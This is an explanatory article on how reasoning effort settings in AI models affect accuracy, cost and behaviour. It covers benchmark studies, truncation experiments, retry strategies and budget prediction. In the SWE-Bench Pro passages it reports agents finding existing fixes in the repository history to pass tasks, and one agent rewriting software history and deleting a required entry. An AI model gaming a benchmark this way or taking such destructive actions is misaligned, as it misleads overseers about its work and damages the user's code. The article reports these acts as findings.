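Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6, at each of their effort levels. They used AIME and GPQA questions and two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench (working at a computer's command line) and SWE-Bench Pro (changing real software). Models often solved more tasks at higher effort. But on Terminal-Bench, every model failed some tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high,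 where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed.

Losses like these don't show that extra effort made a task harder, because each agent attempted each task only once per effort level. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving every task at low effort and an 85% chance at high effort. On 12% of tasks, or about 11 out of 89, it would succeed at low effort and fail at high effort by chance, even though high effort is better on every task. When Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with four runs per task on another benchmark, they found about as many reversals as chance would produce.

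On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The number of calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the model reread the growing conversation on each call.

A good stopping rule would also allow more checking when tokens cost less, but the increase can be small. Suppose the chance of an error starts at 100% and halves with every 100 tokens. If a correct answer is worth $1 and 1,000 tokens cost one cent, the rule stops after 900 tokens. At a tenth of that token price, it stops after 1,300. The agents' costs grew much more than this on tasks that low effort had already solved. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than an allowance that the model fits to the task.

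Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

Higher effort also changed what the agents did, and part of its apparent benefit came from finding existing answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

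Agents checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the software's history and deleted an entry that the test required.

In other recent tests, the benefit of higher effort depended on the model and the task. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis on large business databases, GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every step up in effort. Several other models scored lower at some step, but always by less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

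*CaveBench* (2026) found a bigger contrast on questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The results for individual mechanisms are much less certain because each had only ten questions. Sol's score on one of them fell from 70% to 50%, a difference of two answers.

The best evidence that high effort can do harm comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which scored six models on how well they worked with others. High effort improved the overall scores of five models, but all six got worse at handling conflict. Scores for handling conflict fell on 46 tasks and rose on 20, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more tokens at high effort. On tasks that called for initiative, however, it used its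 tools less, and its success rate fell from 52% to 27%.

### Does lower effort reason better or just stop sooner?

A model at low effort might use each token more efficiently, or it might reason in the same way and stop earlier. Carlon and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with the two gpt-oss models. They let a model finish a question at low or medium effort. Then they had it reason about the same question at high effort, cut it off at the same length, and made it answer. Answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate when the model finished its reasoning than when it was cut off.

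Most of low effort's advantage at 512 tokens came from runs that had finished by then. When both runs were still going, the differences were smaller, and neither setting was consistently better. Lower effort therefore seems to help at short lengths mainly because the model reaches an answer sooner. High effort could still be more accurate when runs are allowed to finish.

They also tested prompts with Qwen3-14B, which has no trained effort levels. When the prompt stated a limit and asked for concise reasoning, the model wrote 12% to 17% less than usual, but the size of the limit had almost no effect. On GPQA, its median length was 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. Fewer than 2% of its runs stayed within the tightest limit.

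An instruction to be concise and prioritise an early answer, without a specific number, worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679. When the researchers stopped the model after 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Telling the model exactly when it would have to stop brought no clear benefit. The instruction to be concise also raised accuracy by 2.7 points among pairs of runs that were both unfinished, so the model was reaching useful conclusions earlier as well as stopping sooner. By 2,048 tokens, any gain in accuracy was too small to be sure of.

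### Who should choose the level?

Effort settings avoid the need to predict an exact amount of reasoning, but someone still has to pick a level before the work starts. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own level from the description of each task. The models' choices were not consistently better than levels assigned at random.

A simple alternative is to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest only if the answer fails a check. If the low level costs $C_L$ and succeeds with probability $q$, and the high level costs $C_H$, the expected cost is

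$$C_L + (1-q)\,C_H$$

This is less than $C_H$ when $q$ is greater than $C_L/C_H$. For GPT-5.6 Sol on easy tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, $C_L$ was $0.27 and $C_H$ was $1.24, so starting at low effort saves money if it succeeds more than 22% of the time. The user only needs a rough estimate of how often low effort succeeds, which they can get from past tasks.

Sun and colleagues found that this method solved at least as many tasks as always using the top level, for every model and benchmark. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and its cost fell by 30.5%, but four of the eight models cost more to run.

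The comparison favours retrying because it allows a second attempt after a failure, while the fixed top level gets only one attempt. A second attempt at the top level would also have solved some of the failed tasks. Retrying also depends on a reliable way to check answers. Programmers can often run tests, but a user would need to know the correct AIME answer already to check it as the experiment did.

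A small network may choose a reasoning budget better than the model does when it states one in words. *Adaptive Thinking* (Li, Hou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduced Sonata, a network that uses the prompt's hidden states to predict how often repeated attempts would agree on an answer. The paper found that low agreement is a sign that a question needs more reasoning, so Sonata gives questions with low predicted agreement a larger budget before the reasoning starts.

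On mathematics, science and programming questions, the method used 20% to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with the same accuracy, and it added less than 0.1% to the computation. These results show that setting a budget in advance can save many tokens without a forecast of how long the model would naturally reason, because the method needs only a sign of whether more reasoning will help. They don't contradict the poor results of models that chose their own effort levels, since the methods, models and many of the tasks were different.

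A stopping rule can also work alongside Sonata's prediction, which can set an upper limit on reasoning based on the prompt. The model can then stop earlier if the run goes well.

### When someone still needs a total

The likely length of the reasoning matters again when there is a deadline. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the user needs an answer within 30 seconds, the model can write at most 1,500 tokens. High effort may be the best choice if the reasoning will finish in time and a poor one if it won't, as the shortened gpt-oss runs showed. So the user needs a rough idea of how long each effort level takes on similar questions, even if software can force an answer at the deadline.

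A price quote also requires a cost estimate before the work begins. Suppose 90% of jobs cost $0.50 and the rest cost $5. The average is $0.95, so a company that handles many jobs could charge $1 for each and still make a small profit. But a customer who pays the actual cost and can't spend more than $1 per job will run out of money on one job in ten. Both need to know how costs vary between jobs, which they can't learn from a rule for when to stop each job.

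With a shared allowance, the right time to stop one task depends on the others, as it did in the *TRIAGE* exams. Suppose an agent has 4,000 tokens for two problems, and successive stretches of 1,000 tokens raise its chance of solving each by these amounts:

| Stretch | Problem A | Problem B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 40 points | 30 points |
| Second | 20 points | 25 points |
| Third | 10 points | 15 points |
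| Fourth | 5 points | 2 points |

If the agent starts with problem A and continues as long as each stretch adds more than one point, it uses all 4,000 tokens on A and gains 75 points. It would gain 115 points by using 2,000 tokens on each problem. To do that, it should leave A when the next stretch would add less than about 15 points, but it can work out that threshold only if it knows roughly what B will need. Anthropic's newest models no longer accept a fixed budget for reasoning, but developers can still give Claude an advisory token budget for a whole agent task.
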